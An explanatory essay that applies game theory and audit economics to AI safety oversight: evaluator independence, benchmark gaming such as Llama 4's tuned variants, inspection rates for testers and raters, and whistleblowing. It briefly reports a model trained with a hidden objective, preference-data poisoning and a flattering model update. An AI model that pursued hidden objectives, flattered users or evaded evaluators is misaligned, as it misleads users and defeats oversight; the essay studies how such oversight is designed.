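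Congress could remove most of the problem by requiring every leading developer to stop at set thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Amodei called regulation the most effective method, because it would bind companies that refuse to cooperate. But Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX", and the accord he signed with six technology companies on 29 September is not legally enforceable.

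The companies were still looking for a common limit at the end of November. Pachocki proposed that, until developers can monitor AI behaviour better, they commit not to cross thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Altman backed him, but Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date. If developers shared the measurements but didn't keep to the limits, they would mainly learn how close their rivals were, which in the race model gives them a reason to cut safety. A few days earlier, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) had asked contributors whether such cooperation needed special legal protection at all.

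An employee who asks her company to slow down may hear that it would fall too far behind if it did so alone, and that it would risk breaking the law if it agreed with other companies to slow down together. The legal concern may be sound, but it doesn't excuse a company from ordinary testing, which requires no such agreement.

### Can companies compete on safety?

Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build carefully and still succeed, and others copy it. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma, business worth $w$ moves from a company that hurries to a careful rival. Hurrying against a careful rival is then worth $4-w$ instead of 4, and being careful against a hurrying rival is worth $w$ instead of 0. If $w$ is above 1, each company does best to be careful whatever the other does.

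Customers will switch products only if they can see the difference and care about it. The April 2025 update is discouraging, because the users in OpenAI's A/B test preferred the flattering model. Business customers may behave differently. A firm that loses files to a careless AI agent suffers the harm directly and can usually tell which product caused it, whereas someone who gets bad advice about a quarrel may never learn that it was bad.

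Anthropic's commercial success is weak evidence that safety attracts customers, who may simply like its programming tools. Stronger evidence would be customers leaving a developer after an independent evaluator published poor safety results, even though the developer's prices and its models' abilities stayed competitive. It would also be good evidence if a rival copied a costly precaution that no law required. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators on the day Amodei made it, but neither company gives up much by promising this until an evaluator finds something that would delay a launch.

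## Can evaluators be independent of the companies they evaluate?

Outside evaluators usually test unreleased models with the permission of the company that built them. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access. But a company that gives access can still control what evaluators see, what they may publish and whether they can return.

### What the developer can give or withhold

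Fees are the most obvious tie between evaluators and developers, and some evaluators refuse them. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. It still depends on developers for access, because only they can open their unreleased models to outsiders. Developers also decide how many days evaluators get and whether they see a model's reasoning or only its answers.

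Developers may also want a say in what evaluators publish. In its August 2025 report on GPT‑5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text, a condition it said did not apply to its other reports. Epoch AI, a research group, built the mathematics test FrontierMath with OpenAI's money but revealed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on it. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to disclose it to the mathematicians who wrote the questions.

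Incentives from repeat work and future jobs are harder to detect because nobody has to write them down. A firm that hopes to test the next model has a reason to be easy to work with on the current one, and a tester may hope for a job at the developer, where employees' shares can be worth millions. Evaluators also need cooperative staff inside the developer. OpenAI has dismissed Tomek Korbak, METR's main contact there, and whatever the real reason, the next contact will probably be more careful about what to tell an evaluator.

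### How a developer could buy silence

Tirole (1985) explains in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* how these ties can corrupt supervision. His model puts a supervisor between a principal and an agent, and the supervisor sees something about the agent's work that the principal can't. In his example, an engineer inspects a sample of the parts a worker makes and reports how many are faulty. For AI, the principal could be a government, the agent a developer and the supervisor an evaluator.

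If the principal can see every payment, he can get honest reports for a fixed wage. He pays the engineer the same whatever she reports, so she gains nothing by lying, and he pays the worker according to her report. This fails if the worker can secretly reward the engineer. A clean report earns the worker more money, which the two can share, so she reports as few faults as she can get away with. In Tirole's extreme case, where the principal sees only that the parts arrived, her reports become worthless and he might as well not hire her. If he later sees something related to the parts' true quality, he can tie her pay to that instead. Tirole expects most hidden rewards to be favours, not cash.

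To prevent such a bargain, the principal has to make honesty worth more to the evaluator than anything the developer would give her for silence. Suppose that silence saves the developer $S$, that each dollar it spends on favours is worth $\lambda$ dollars to her, and that reporting honestly is worth $h$ to her, counting pay, reputation and conscience. She reports the fault if

$$h > \lambda S$$

Suppose reporting a serious fault would cause a delay costing the developer $2 million, and each dollar the developer spends on favours is worth 25 cents to the evaluator. Honesty must then be worth more than $500,000 to her. If a ban on working for the developer afterwards cut the value of favours to 5 cents per dollar, that threshold would fall to $100,000. A larger fine for the developer would raise $S$, and so raise the amount it would pay for silence.

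The principal could also raise $h$ by paying evaluators for every fault they report, but that would tempt them to exaggerate. Paying only for faults that another team can reproduce would be safer.

Tirole argues that long relationships make secret bargains easier to keep, because each side can repay a favour later. He offers this as a reason organisations use consultants and move civil servants between posts. He has little direct evidence, and he calls some of it casual. That evidence includes studies by the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in France's state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers and told managers little.

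The two sides can also strike a bargain before anyone has found a fault. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends the model to an agent who pays the supervisor not to look. An AI evaluator might agree to leave an awkward test out of her plan. This would be hard to expose because there would be no suppressed result to leak.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

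Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Before the experiment, plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. Proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably skipping some of them.

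The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of the plants, which they picked at random, they changed the rules for two years:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
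- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges repeat some readings at plants under the old rules. Auditors at these plants reported airborne particles above the legal limit in 7% of cases, while the colleges found them above it in 59%. The auditors reported 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% for the colleges. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

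The new rules cut that to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported violations more often under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. But auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

Plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water pollution. A few plants under the old rules had very high readings, and when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had a history of violations.

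The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because mainly the dirtiest plants cleaned up. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but every auditor under the new rules became eligible at the same time. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that the gains could fade if the people doing the repeat checks colluded with the auditors.

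The regulator approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012 and cited the study in the revised version of January 2015, according to 3ie, which supported the research. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the 2015 guidelines require random assignment of auditors.

### Few testers and no meter

A common fund would be easy to copy for AI. Developers could pay into it based on how much computing power they use for training, and a public body could pay evaluators from it at a fixed rate.

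Random assignment would be harder for AI evaluations than it was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms worked in the first year, because only a few groups can test a leading AI model for dangerous abilities. If there were three, each would evaluate the same developer about once every three models and could still hope for favours. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. That would save an AI evaluator effort, but it would also create the long relationship that worries Tirole. As a compromise, a public body could assign an evaluator to a developer for two models in a row and then keep it away from that developer for a few years.

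A deeper problem is that no instrument can measure how dangerous a model is, whereas the colleges in Gujarat could measure the same chemical at the same outlet. An evaluator who reports that a model can't carry out a cyberattack may be right, or she may not have tried hard enough to make it succeed. A second team that gets a different answer may simply be more skilled. If the fund paid evaluators to agree with one another, they might all run the same standard tests and stop looking for anything unusual.

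Later economists were less pessimistic about supervisors whose claims nobody can verify. In Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort's *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (2003), such supervision is still valuable if the supervisor and the agent bargain without knowing everything about each other. An evaluator and a developer may struggle to agree on a price for silence if, for example, the developer doesn't know how much the evaluator has found.

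Another team can also check some of an evaluator's work directly. It can rerun her scripted tests with the same settings, or give her a model with a known fault, as a company gives its raters golden questions. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical argument by Rahman (2012) for the second kind of check, in which the principal secretly changes something and sees whether the supervisor reports it.

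In a similar exercise in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model, failed. This suggests that a poor result can reflect what the developer let the evaluator see. The exercise tested the teams' skill more than their honesty, because nobody had offered them an incentive to hide what they found.

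### Developers who know the test

An honest evaluator can still mislead the public if the developer has prepared the model for her particular test. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, study a developer that doesn't cheat by training on the actual questions. It knows which skills the test covers and concentrates on those. The evaluator wants a model that does well on everything that matters to society:

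$$u(\theta) = \sum_f \mu(f)\, f(\theta)$$

Here $f(\theta)$ is the score of model $\theta$ on task $f$, and $\mu(f)$ is how much that task matters. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks, and the developer may know others.

Suppose three harms matter equally: flattery, help with weapons and emotional dependence. The evaluator has tests for only the first two. Let the score for each, out of 100, be 100 times the square root of the share of effort the developer puts into it. If the evaluator publishes her list, the developer splits its effort between two harms. If she keeps the list private and the developer thinks that all three are equally likely to be on it, the developer covers all three:

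| | Flattery | Weapons | Dependence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator publishes her list | 71 | 71 | 0 | 47 |
| Evaluator keeps it private | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |

The private list produces a better model even though its scores on the evaluator's own two tests are lower. Truong and colleagues prove that whenever an evaluator's knowledge is incomplete, a fixed public test can lead the developer to choose a worse model than it could have built. With a random private test, the possible loss depends on how far the developer's guess about the test differs from what society cares about. The method works in this example because the developer overestimates the evaluator, and it can't help with a danger that neither has thought of.

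The developer also learns what the evaluator knows as it sees more of her tests. If she reveals $k$ tasks in each of $t$ rounds, out of $N$ tasks that matter, the limit that Truong and colleagues prove for the resulting loss grows in proportion to

$$\frac{kt}{kt+N}$$

With 400 tasks in total and 8 revealed per round, this fraction is 17% after ten rounds and 50% after fifty. With 32 revealed per round, it is 44% after ten rounds. The evaluator could use fewer tasks, but her scores would then depend more on luck. A test with 2 tasks has about twice the random error of a test with 8.

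The evaluator can recover by adding tasks in areas she had missed, for example after users report harm that no test predicted. In simulations based on the answers of 48 AI systems to a large exam, the loss kept growing if the evaluator never corrected her test but peaked and then fell if she did. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is how many public tests operate. However, the developers in these simulations were mathematical formulas, and real companies' beliefs about a private test are hard to measure. Adding tasks is also slow. HELM, a well-known set of public tests, gained only about 20 new benchmarks in five years.

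Outsiders can't check a private test, so they can't tell whether the evaluator dropped a question as a favour to the company. This problem matters more once collusion is possible. The evaluator could publish the questions after retiring them, or deposit the full test with a public body before seeing the model.

### What happened with Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had scored 1417 in LM Arena's public voting, which put it in second place. But Meta had submitted a version tuned for conversation, which its announcement called experimental. The downloadable version was ranked later and came 32nd. LM Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, and LM Arena then tightened its rules.

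Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was critical of the company's direction. His account is compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, because a company can pick the best version of its model for each test without training any version on the questions.

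A developer that tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score can get a higher score even if no version is better than the others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LM Arena before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and chance gave each score a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. LM Arena disputed the claim that its system was unfair. It could remove this advantage by publishing every variant's score, but developers might then submit fewer models. LM Arena needs those submissions, and it has since begun selling evaluation services to the companies it ranks.

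### Who chooses, pays and can dismiss

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who can end the work | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old rules | The plant | The plant | The plant | The plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat's experiment | The researchers, at random | A common fund | Not the plant | The plant and the regulator |
| METR's test of GPT‑5 | OpenAI and METR, by agreement | METR's donors | Either side | The public, once OpenAI approved the text |
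| Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute | The government and the developer | Taxpayers | Either side | Both, and the public if the institute publishes |

METR and the British institute avoid taking fees, but a developer can still refuse them access to its next model. Fixed-term contracts would help if they covered several models and let the evaluator publish after a set delay. During the delay, the developer could ask the evaluator to remove details that would help an attacker, but not to change its conclusions.

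The embedded evaluators promised in September 2026 could see much more. Someone working inside a company can examine models that it may never release and hear its testers' doubts first-hand. But the promises are voluntary, so the company decides whether to admit evaluators and can send them away, no matter who pays them.

Daily contact may also affect her judgment. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work by Max Bazerman and others, who suggested that auditors can't stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The experiment in Gujarat shows that better incentives can overcome some of this loss of impartiality, but those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant. An embedded evaluator might eat lunch with the developer's staff every day. She could send her findings to a colleague outside the company who has never met the staff and who decides what to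 publish.

California's AB 1405 centres on a state register of AI auditors. A register can expose auditors with a bad record, but the company normally still chooses an auditor from the list, pays them and can hire a different one the next year. The company may also be the only one to see the full report. Gujarat already had stricter safeguards than a register when its auditors were falsifying readings. The regulator had to recertify auditors every two years and could strike them off for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

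The audit duty in Illinois's SB 315 addresses a different weakness, which is that companies can decline voluntary audits. But audits were compulsory in Gujarat too, and a plant that failed to submit one risked closure. A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can meet the duty by hiring a lenient one. The duty would be much more useful if the state assigned the auditor and received the full report at the same time as the company.

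The White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. An auditor who answers to the board has some protection from managers trying to meet a launch date. But the directors also want the company to succeed. Because the accord is voluntary, nobody can take a company to court for replacing an auditor it dislikes or keeping the auditor's findings private.

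Developers could agree to make evaluators more independent by paying for evaluations through a common fund and letting a public body choose who evaluates each company. The most convincing sign of independence would be that an evaluator published a damaging report and still received the company's next model on the same terms.

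## How much checking is needed, and do harsher penalties help?

Independent evaluators can't repeat every test, and managers can't repeat all their staff's work. Checking rarely and punishing severely can work, but only if inspectors keep checking once everyone follows the rules. This approach is appealing because a penalty costs a company almost nothing until someone breaks a rule.

### The inspection game

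An inspection game is a game between someone who may break a rule and an inspector for whom checking is costly. Suppose a company requires its testers to search every new model for flattery by hand. A tester who skips the search gains $g = 10$ in saved time. If her manager inspects her work, he finds out, and she pays a penalty of $P = 50$, such as a lost bonus. An inspection costs the company $c = 2$. Finding a breach is worth $b = 10$, because the company can then redo the search before the launch. Each cell gives the tester's payoff, then the company's:

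| | Manager inspects | Manager doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester skips the search** | −40, −2 | 10, −10 |
| **Tester does the search** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable here, as with the rater and the supervisor who could check only one batch. If the tester always does the search, the manager stops inspecting, and once he stops, she starts skipping the search. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where he inspects with some probability and she does the search with some probability.

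If he inspects with probability $q$, skipping is worth $10 - 50q$ to her on average, and doing the search is worth 0. If she skips with probability $p$, the company loses $10p$ on average without an inspection and 2 with one. Each is willing to mix only if both options are equally good, so

$$q = \frac{g}{P} = \frac{10}{50} = 20\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad p = \frac{c}{b} = \frac{2}{10} = 20\%$$

The same rates could describe a large company where 20 of every 100 testers skip the search and managers inspect 20 of every 100 reports, even if nobody decides at random.

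Suppose the company doubles the penalty to 100. The inspection rate falls by half, to 10%, but the breach rate stays at 20%.

### Why a bigger penalty may change nothing

This result comes from Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*. He contrasts deciding whether to carry an umbrella with deciding whether to speed. The chance of rain doesn't depend on whether someone carries an umbrella, but police patrol more when drivers speed and less when they don't. Tsebelis calls treating the police like the weather the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". In his view, economists commit it when they take the chance of being caught as given and conclude that heavier penalties reduce crime.

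Doubling the penalty makes testers skip fewer searches at first. The manager then notices that his inspections rarely find anything, so he inspects less, and testers start skipping again until the breach rate is back at 20%. Below that rate he would rather not inspect at all, and above it he would inspect everything. He weighs the cost of inspecting against the value of finding a breach, and doesn't consider the size of the testers' penalty.

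| What changes | Inspection rate | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% |
| The penalty doubles to 100 | 10% | 20% |
| Skipping saves half as much time | 10% | 20% |
| An inspection costs half as much | 20% | 10% |
| Finding a breach is worth twice as much | 20% | 10% |

The third row is as surprising as the second, because we would expect people to search more when searching is less tedious. For organisations, Tsebelis concludes that larger penalties and rewards let managers monitor less, but that reducing breaches requires changing the payoffs of whoever does the monitoring.

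Tsebelis's evidence is indirect. He cites a 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences, which found the research too weak to confirm that penalties deter crime. But failing to establish an effect doesn't show that there is none. Tsebelis himself notes that legislators may also raise penalties because crime is rising, which can hide a deterrent effect in the figures.

A laboratory experiment avoids that problem because the researcher can change only the penalty. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, designed one to test the game's prediction that higher punishment reduces inspections and leaves crime unchanged. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) also covers rewards for inspectors. In theory, paying inspectors more should reduce crime without increasing inspections. An AI company could run a similar trial by raising the penalty in a random half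 of its teams and recording both breaches and inspections for a year. If it recorded only the first month, it might mistake a temporary drop in breaches for a lasting one.

### When penalties do matter

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) argue in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* that Tsebelis's result holds only in special conditions. Even when both sides choose at the same time, it requires a fixed set of separate options and a small enough change in the payoffs.

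If the penalty for skipping the search were only 8, the tester would skip it every time, because she would still come out 2 ahead when caught. Raising the penalty to 50 would cut breaches from 100% to 20%, but raising it further would not reduce them any more.

The options matter because a manager can usually choose how often to inspect, not just whether to inspect. Suppose each extra inspection costs more than the last because it takes him away from increasingly important work. Let the next inspection cost $10q$ when he is already inspecting a share $q$ of reports. When he inspects 20% of reports, the next inspection costs 2, as before, and 20% of testers skip the search. If the penalty doubles, he needs to inspect only 10% of reports to make testers indifferent. The next inspection then costs only 1, so it is worthwhile even if just 10% of testers skip the search. In this version, doubling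 the penalty halves both inspections and breaches.

This seems closer to how a busy manager works. Tsebelis's result is therefore better read as a warning that inspectors will respond to a new penalty than as proof that penalties are useless.

In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), Bianco argues for treating inspection as a repeated game rather than a single encounter. A manager and a tester meet again with every new model, so the manager might inspect more than is worthwhile today to build a reputation for strictness. But in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, Andreozzi (2008) studies one long-serving policeman who faces many short-sighted offenders, and finds that a forward-looking inspector might tolerate more violations than a short-sighted one.

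### Announcing the rate and keeping to it

A manager can do much better by committing to an inspection rate in advance. If he commits to inspecting a random 21% of reports, just above $g/P$, a tester who skips the search can expect $10 - 0.21 \times 50 = -0.5$, so no tester gains by skipping it. Inspections cost the company an average of 0.42 per report, compared with a loss of 2 per report in the original equilibrium.

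Larger penalties help here because they let the manager deter testers with less checking. With a penalty of 100, the manager can promise to check only 11% of reports, at a cost of 0.22 per report, and testers still obey.

Rasmusen (2005), in a chapter of a game theory textbook, makes the same comparison for a tax authority. Preventing or catching a cheat is worth 4 to the authority, and obeying the law costs a taxpayer 1. Suppose an audit costs 2 and the fine is 5. If both sides choose at the same time, half the taxpayers cheat, the authority audits 20% of them, and its average payoff is 2. If it announces a 20% audit rate first and sticks to it, everyone obeys and its payoff rises to 3.6. The number of audits is the same in both cases, and the authority gains only because taxpayers know it will carry them out even when nobody is cheating.

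Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, finds the same pattern when an inspector has a limited number of inspections to use over time. Committing to the random schedule doesn't change the schedule itself, but it leads the other side to act legally as long as some inspections remain.

Tsebelis considered a police force that moves first and concluded that moving first made no difference. He argued that if the police patrolled more than the equilibrium rate, drivers would stop speeding and the police would then want to patrol less. That is true, but it matters only if the police are free to cut patrols. Likewise, a manager who can cancel inspections whenever they stop finding anything is only predicting that inspections will continue, without committing to them.

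When a successful inspection scheme finds nothing for a year, it looks like a waste of money, and someone will propose spending the budget on something else. A company could make the scheme harder to cancel by having software select reports at random, setting aside money that managers can't move, and telling the board how many inspections took place. The repeat checks on Gujarat's pollution auditors were a commitment of this kind.

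### Why not use a huge penalty and almost no checks?

With a penalty of 500, the manager could in theory inspect only 2.1% of reports, but testers have to believe that the inspections happen. At that rate, a tester who submits 50 reports has a 35% chance of never seeing an inspection, and she may then reasonably conclude that there are none. At a rate of 21%, she would almost certainly see at least one.

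Inspectors also make mistakes. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, study inspectors who announce their procedures in advance but may raise false alarms. Suppose an inspection catches 90% of testers who skipped the search and wrongly accuses 5% of those who did it. Obeying the rule no longer protects a tester completely, so the rate needed to deter her rises:

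$$q > \frac{g}{(0.90 - 0.05)P}$$

With a penalty of 50, the manager must inspect about 23.5% of reports, and honest testers lose an average of 0.59 per report to false accusations. A penalty of 500 needs a tenth as many inspections and leaves this average unchanged, but the loss falls on fewer people. About one honest report in 850 is wrongly penalized, instead of one in 85, and its author loses 500 instead of 50. Most people would prefer the smaller, more frequent losses, and a company that dismissed a good tester by mistake would probably frighten her colleagues as well.

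False alarms are a particular problem for safety work because the rules often leave room for judgment. For example, an inspector can establish that a tester never opened the model, but it is much harder to show that she searched carelessly.

### Spreading a few checks over many places

So far the manager has had one rule to enforce, but a company has many and can't inspect everything at a rate of 21%. Kim and colleagues propose allocating audits with Stackelberg security games. In these games, a defender with few resources commits to a random pattern of checks, and an attacker observes the pattern and then picks one target. Each target has four payoffs, one for each side if the target is checked and one for each if it isn't.

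Suppose a company has two batches of ratings each week, one on requests for help with weapons and one on flattery, and its only auditor has time to recheck one of them. An attacker can also corrupt one batch. If the auditor checks the corrupted batch, he repairs it and there is no harm. Otherwise, the harm is 30 for the weapons batch and 10 for the flattery batch.

| Chance of checking weapons | Chance of checking flattery | Average harm if the attacker picks weapons | Average harm if the attacker picks flattery |
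|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 10 |
| 50% | 50% | 15 | 5 |
| 75% | 25% | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The attacker picks whichever batch does more harm, so the auditor wants the larger of the last two numbers to be as small as possible. If the auditor checks weapons with probability $x$, this happens when $30(1-x) = 10x$, so $x = 75\%$. Always checking the more dangerous batch is worse, because it leaves the other one unchecked.

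Kim and colleagues apply this first to rating data. They cite research in which attackers noticeably changed a model's answers by corrupting only 1% to 5% of the preference data, so an auditor who rechecks ratings at random could easily miss the corrupted ones. They suggest concentrating on the ratings that most influence the model and on raters who behave unusually, while keeping some checks random so that nobody can predict them. They then apply it to evaluation, where a company has to divide a limited number of reviewers among fields such as coding, medicine and law. Coding errors may be more frequent, but medical errors can do far more harm. The "attacker" here can stand for uncertainty about where the worst failures will occur.

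Security agencies have used such games to plan patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, assign US air marshals to flights, and plan US Coast Guard patrols. According to Kim and colleagues, the games have saved the US government more than $100 million. Milind Tambe, a co-author of the paper, helped develop these systems, so he knows them well but isn't a neutral judge. Kim and colleagues only propose applying the games to AI, in a conference track for new ideas, and report no field trial.

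To try it, a company would first need to know the payoffs. An airport can list its terminals and estimate the damage from an attack on each. A company would have to know how much each corrupted rating changes the finished model, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge is difficult when ratings are noisy, raters may collude and the data keep changing.

The company would also need to know what raters can observe. Raters can't realistically know the full audit plan, but Kim and colleagues point out that they can partly learn which samples or raters tend to be rechecked. They therefore assume full knowledge as a precaution, reasoning that a plan that works against fully informed raters will probably also work against raters who know less.

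Finally, the auditor has to be able to recognise a breach. Expert reviewers, weaker AI models and automated tests make different errors, and Kim and colleagues say there is no unified way to include them in a single game. An unusual rating may also be an honest disagreement rather than a breach.

The best allocation is different for a rater who skims to save time, because she doesn't care which batch does more harm. If skimming either batch gains her 10 and the penalty is 50, the auditor can deter her by checking each batch slightly more than 20% of the time. That takes less than half of his weeks, and he doesn't need to favour weapons. If the penalty is only 15, he would have to check each batch two thirds of the time, and he can't do that for both. He should then check the weapons ratings often enough to deter skimming there and use his remaining time on flattery. Raising the penalty to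 just over 20 would let him deter skimming in both. A moderate increase in the penalty is most useful when, as here, an auditor is willing to check but doesn't have time to check every batch often enough.

### Who is the inspector in an AI company?

For safety rules inside a company, the inspector is often a manager who also has a launch date to meet. Catching a tester who skipped a search may be worth 10 to the company and much less to the manager. Say he gets credit worth 6 for catching it but loses 5 when the launch slips. His net gain is 1, less than the 2 he loses by inspecting, assuming he bears that loss himself. Because of his stake in the launch, he never inspects, and the tester always skips the search, whether the penalty in the staff handbook is 50 or 5,000.

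Many developer staff already face a very large penalty. The engineer in month 24 of her share grant would lose $4.32 million if the company dismissed her. If skipping a test saved her effort she valued at $20,000, a 0.5% chance of being inspected and dismissed would be enough to deter her. A harsher penalty would add almost no deterrence, but someone would still have to inspect one case in 200. Raters can have much less to lose. Deterring a rater who gains $50 by skimming a batch and has only $300 of work left to lose takes about a 17% chance of being caught.

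The company could move inspections from the launch manager to an internal auditor, but paying her for each breach she finds would give her a stake in breaches continuing. Suppose she earns 10 per breach found and bears the cost of 2 per inspection herself. She would have no reason to commit to inspecting 21% of reports, because everyone would obey and she would lose 0.42 per report. At 19%, everyone would skip the search and she would gain 1.52 per report.

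Judging the auditor by the number of breaches she finds causes another problem, even without a bonus. She finds six breaches whether she inspects 10 reports in 100 when 60% of testers skip the search, or 30 when 20% do. Directors who see only that number can't tell a lax auditor from a diligent one. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses this kind of delegation and concludes that when several levels of monitoring produce the same number of detected offenders, the authority can secure only the lowest. Raising the expected punishment can even reduce deterrence, because it lowers the maximum level of monitoring the authority can secure. But the paper also concludes that only high levels of monitoring are possible when monitors care strongly about preventing offences, which is a good reason to choose an auditor who believes in the rules.

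It would be safer to pay her a fixed salary for doing the announced number of inspections and to have someone else repeat a few of them. The directors should see how many reports she inspected as well as how many breaches she found. This assumes that she reports what she finds, which she may not do if the people she inspects can offer her favours.

A company can also make inspections cheaper, which reduces breaches even if nobody can commit to an inspection rate. This is easiest when following the rule leaves a record, as with the review that xAI promised for changes to Grok's prompts. Software can check every change for a reviewer's approval, rather than just a sample, at almost no cost. A tester's search for flattery leaves much less to check, so an auditor would have to repeat part of it, perhaps for an afternoon. The company would need to pay for that time even in years when every tester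 had done the work.

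## What makes it possible to report a breach or stop a release?

Inspectors see only a sample of the work, but the people who build and test a model often know about a fault long before anyone inspects it. Their knowledge protects users only if one of them reports the fault and someone who receives the report can stop the release.

### When several people see the same breach

Suppose several testers notice that a new model breaks the rule against flattery. Each gains 10 if managers find out, no matter who tells them, but the tester who tells them also loses 5, perhaps through a bad review. Each therefore hopes a colleague will report the breach. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this problem in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985).

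Let $n$ be the number of witnesses, $b$ the benefit to each of a report, and $c$ the cost to the reporter. A tester who reports gets $b-c$ for certain. If each of the others stays silent with probability $q$, a tester who says nothing gets $b$ unless they all stay silent too, so her average payoff is $b(1-q^{n-1})$. In the equilibrium where everyone uses the same mixed strategy, the two options are equally good:

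$$b - c = b(1-q^{n-1}) \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{1/(n-1)}$$

The chance that nobody reports is then

$$q^n = \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{n/(n-1)}$$

A lone witness would always report, because 10 is more than 5. With two witnesses, each stays silent half the time, and the chance that neither reports is 25%. With ten, each stays silent about 93% of the time, and the chance that nobody reports rises to 46%.

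*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that people in the laboratory volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But groups with no volunteer became rarer as group size grew, a better result than the theory predicts. Extra witnesses therefore probably make a report more likely, though by less than if each were as likely to speak as a lone witness.

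The game also has equilibria in which exactly one person reports and the others rely on her. A company can create such an equilibrium by naming a tester who must report any breach her team finds. She still prefers to report, since nobody else will. The company should rotate the job so that the same person doesn't bear the burden every time.

Something like the volunteer's dilemma seems to have existed at Anthropic before September 2026. The Irish Times reported that when Coxon resigned and publicly criticised the industry, a colleague wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying". Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published similar warnings. A second volunteer achieves nothing in the basic game, so these later warnings suggest that Coxon had made it safer to speak, or that executives find many voices harder to ignore than one.

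Some staff have tried to share the risk more deliberately. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff that week. It aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". She also urged people who stayed in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage. If five testers sign one report and a career penalty of 5 is spread evenly, each risks a penalty of 1. But a company could still punish all five in full, and staff who discuss confidential work in private chats may give it a reason to.

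### Anonymity, protection, rewards and escrow

A company or a legislature can change the costs and benefits in several ways. One is escrow, in which a third party keeps a report sealed until a second person files one about the same matter. Ayres and Unkovic proposed this in *Information Escrows* (2012). The table uses invented numbers:

| Arrangement | Benefit | Cost | No report reaches managers: 2 witnesses | No report reaches managers: 10 witnesses |
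|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary report | 10 | 5 | 25% | 46% |
| Anonymous form | 10 | 2 | 4% | 17% |
| Anonymous form, but managers can't ask questions | 5 | 2 | 16% | 36% |
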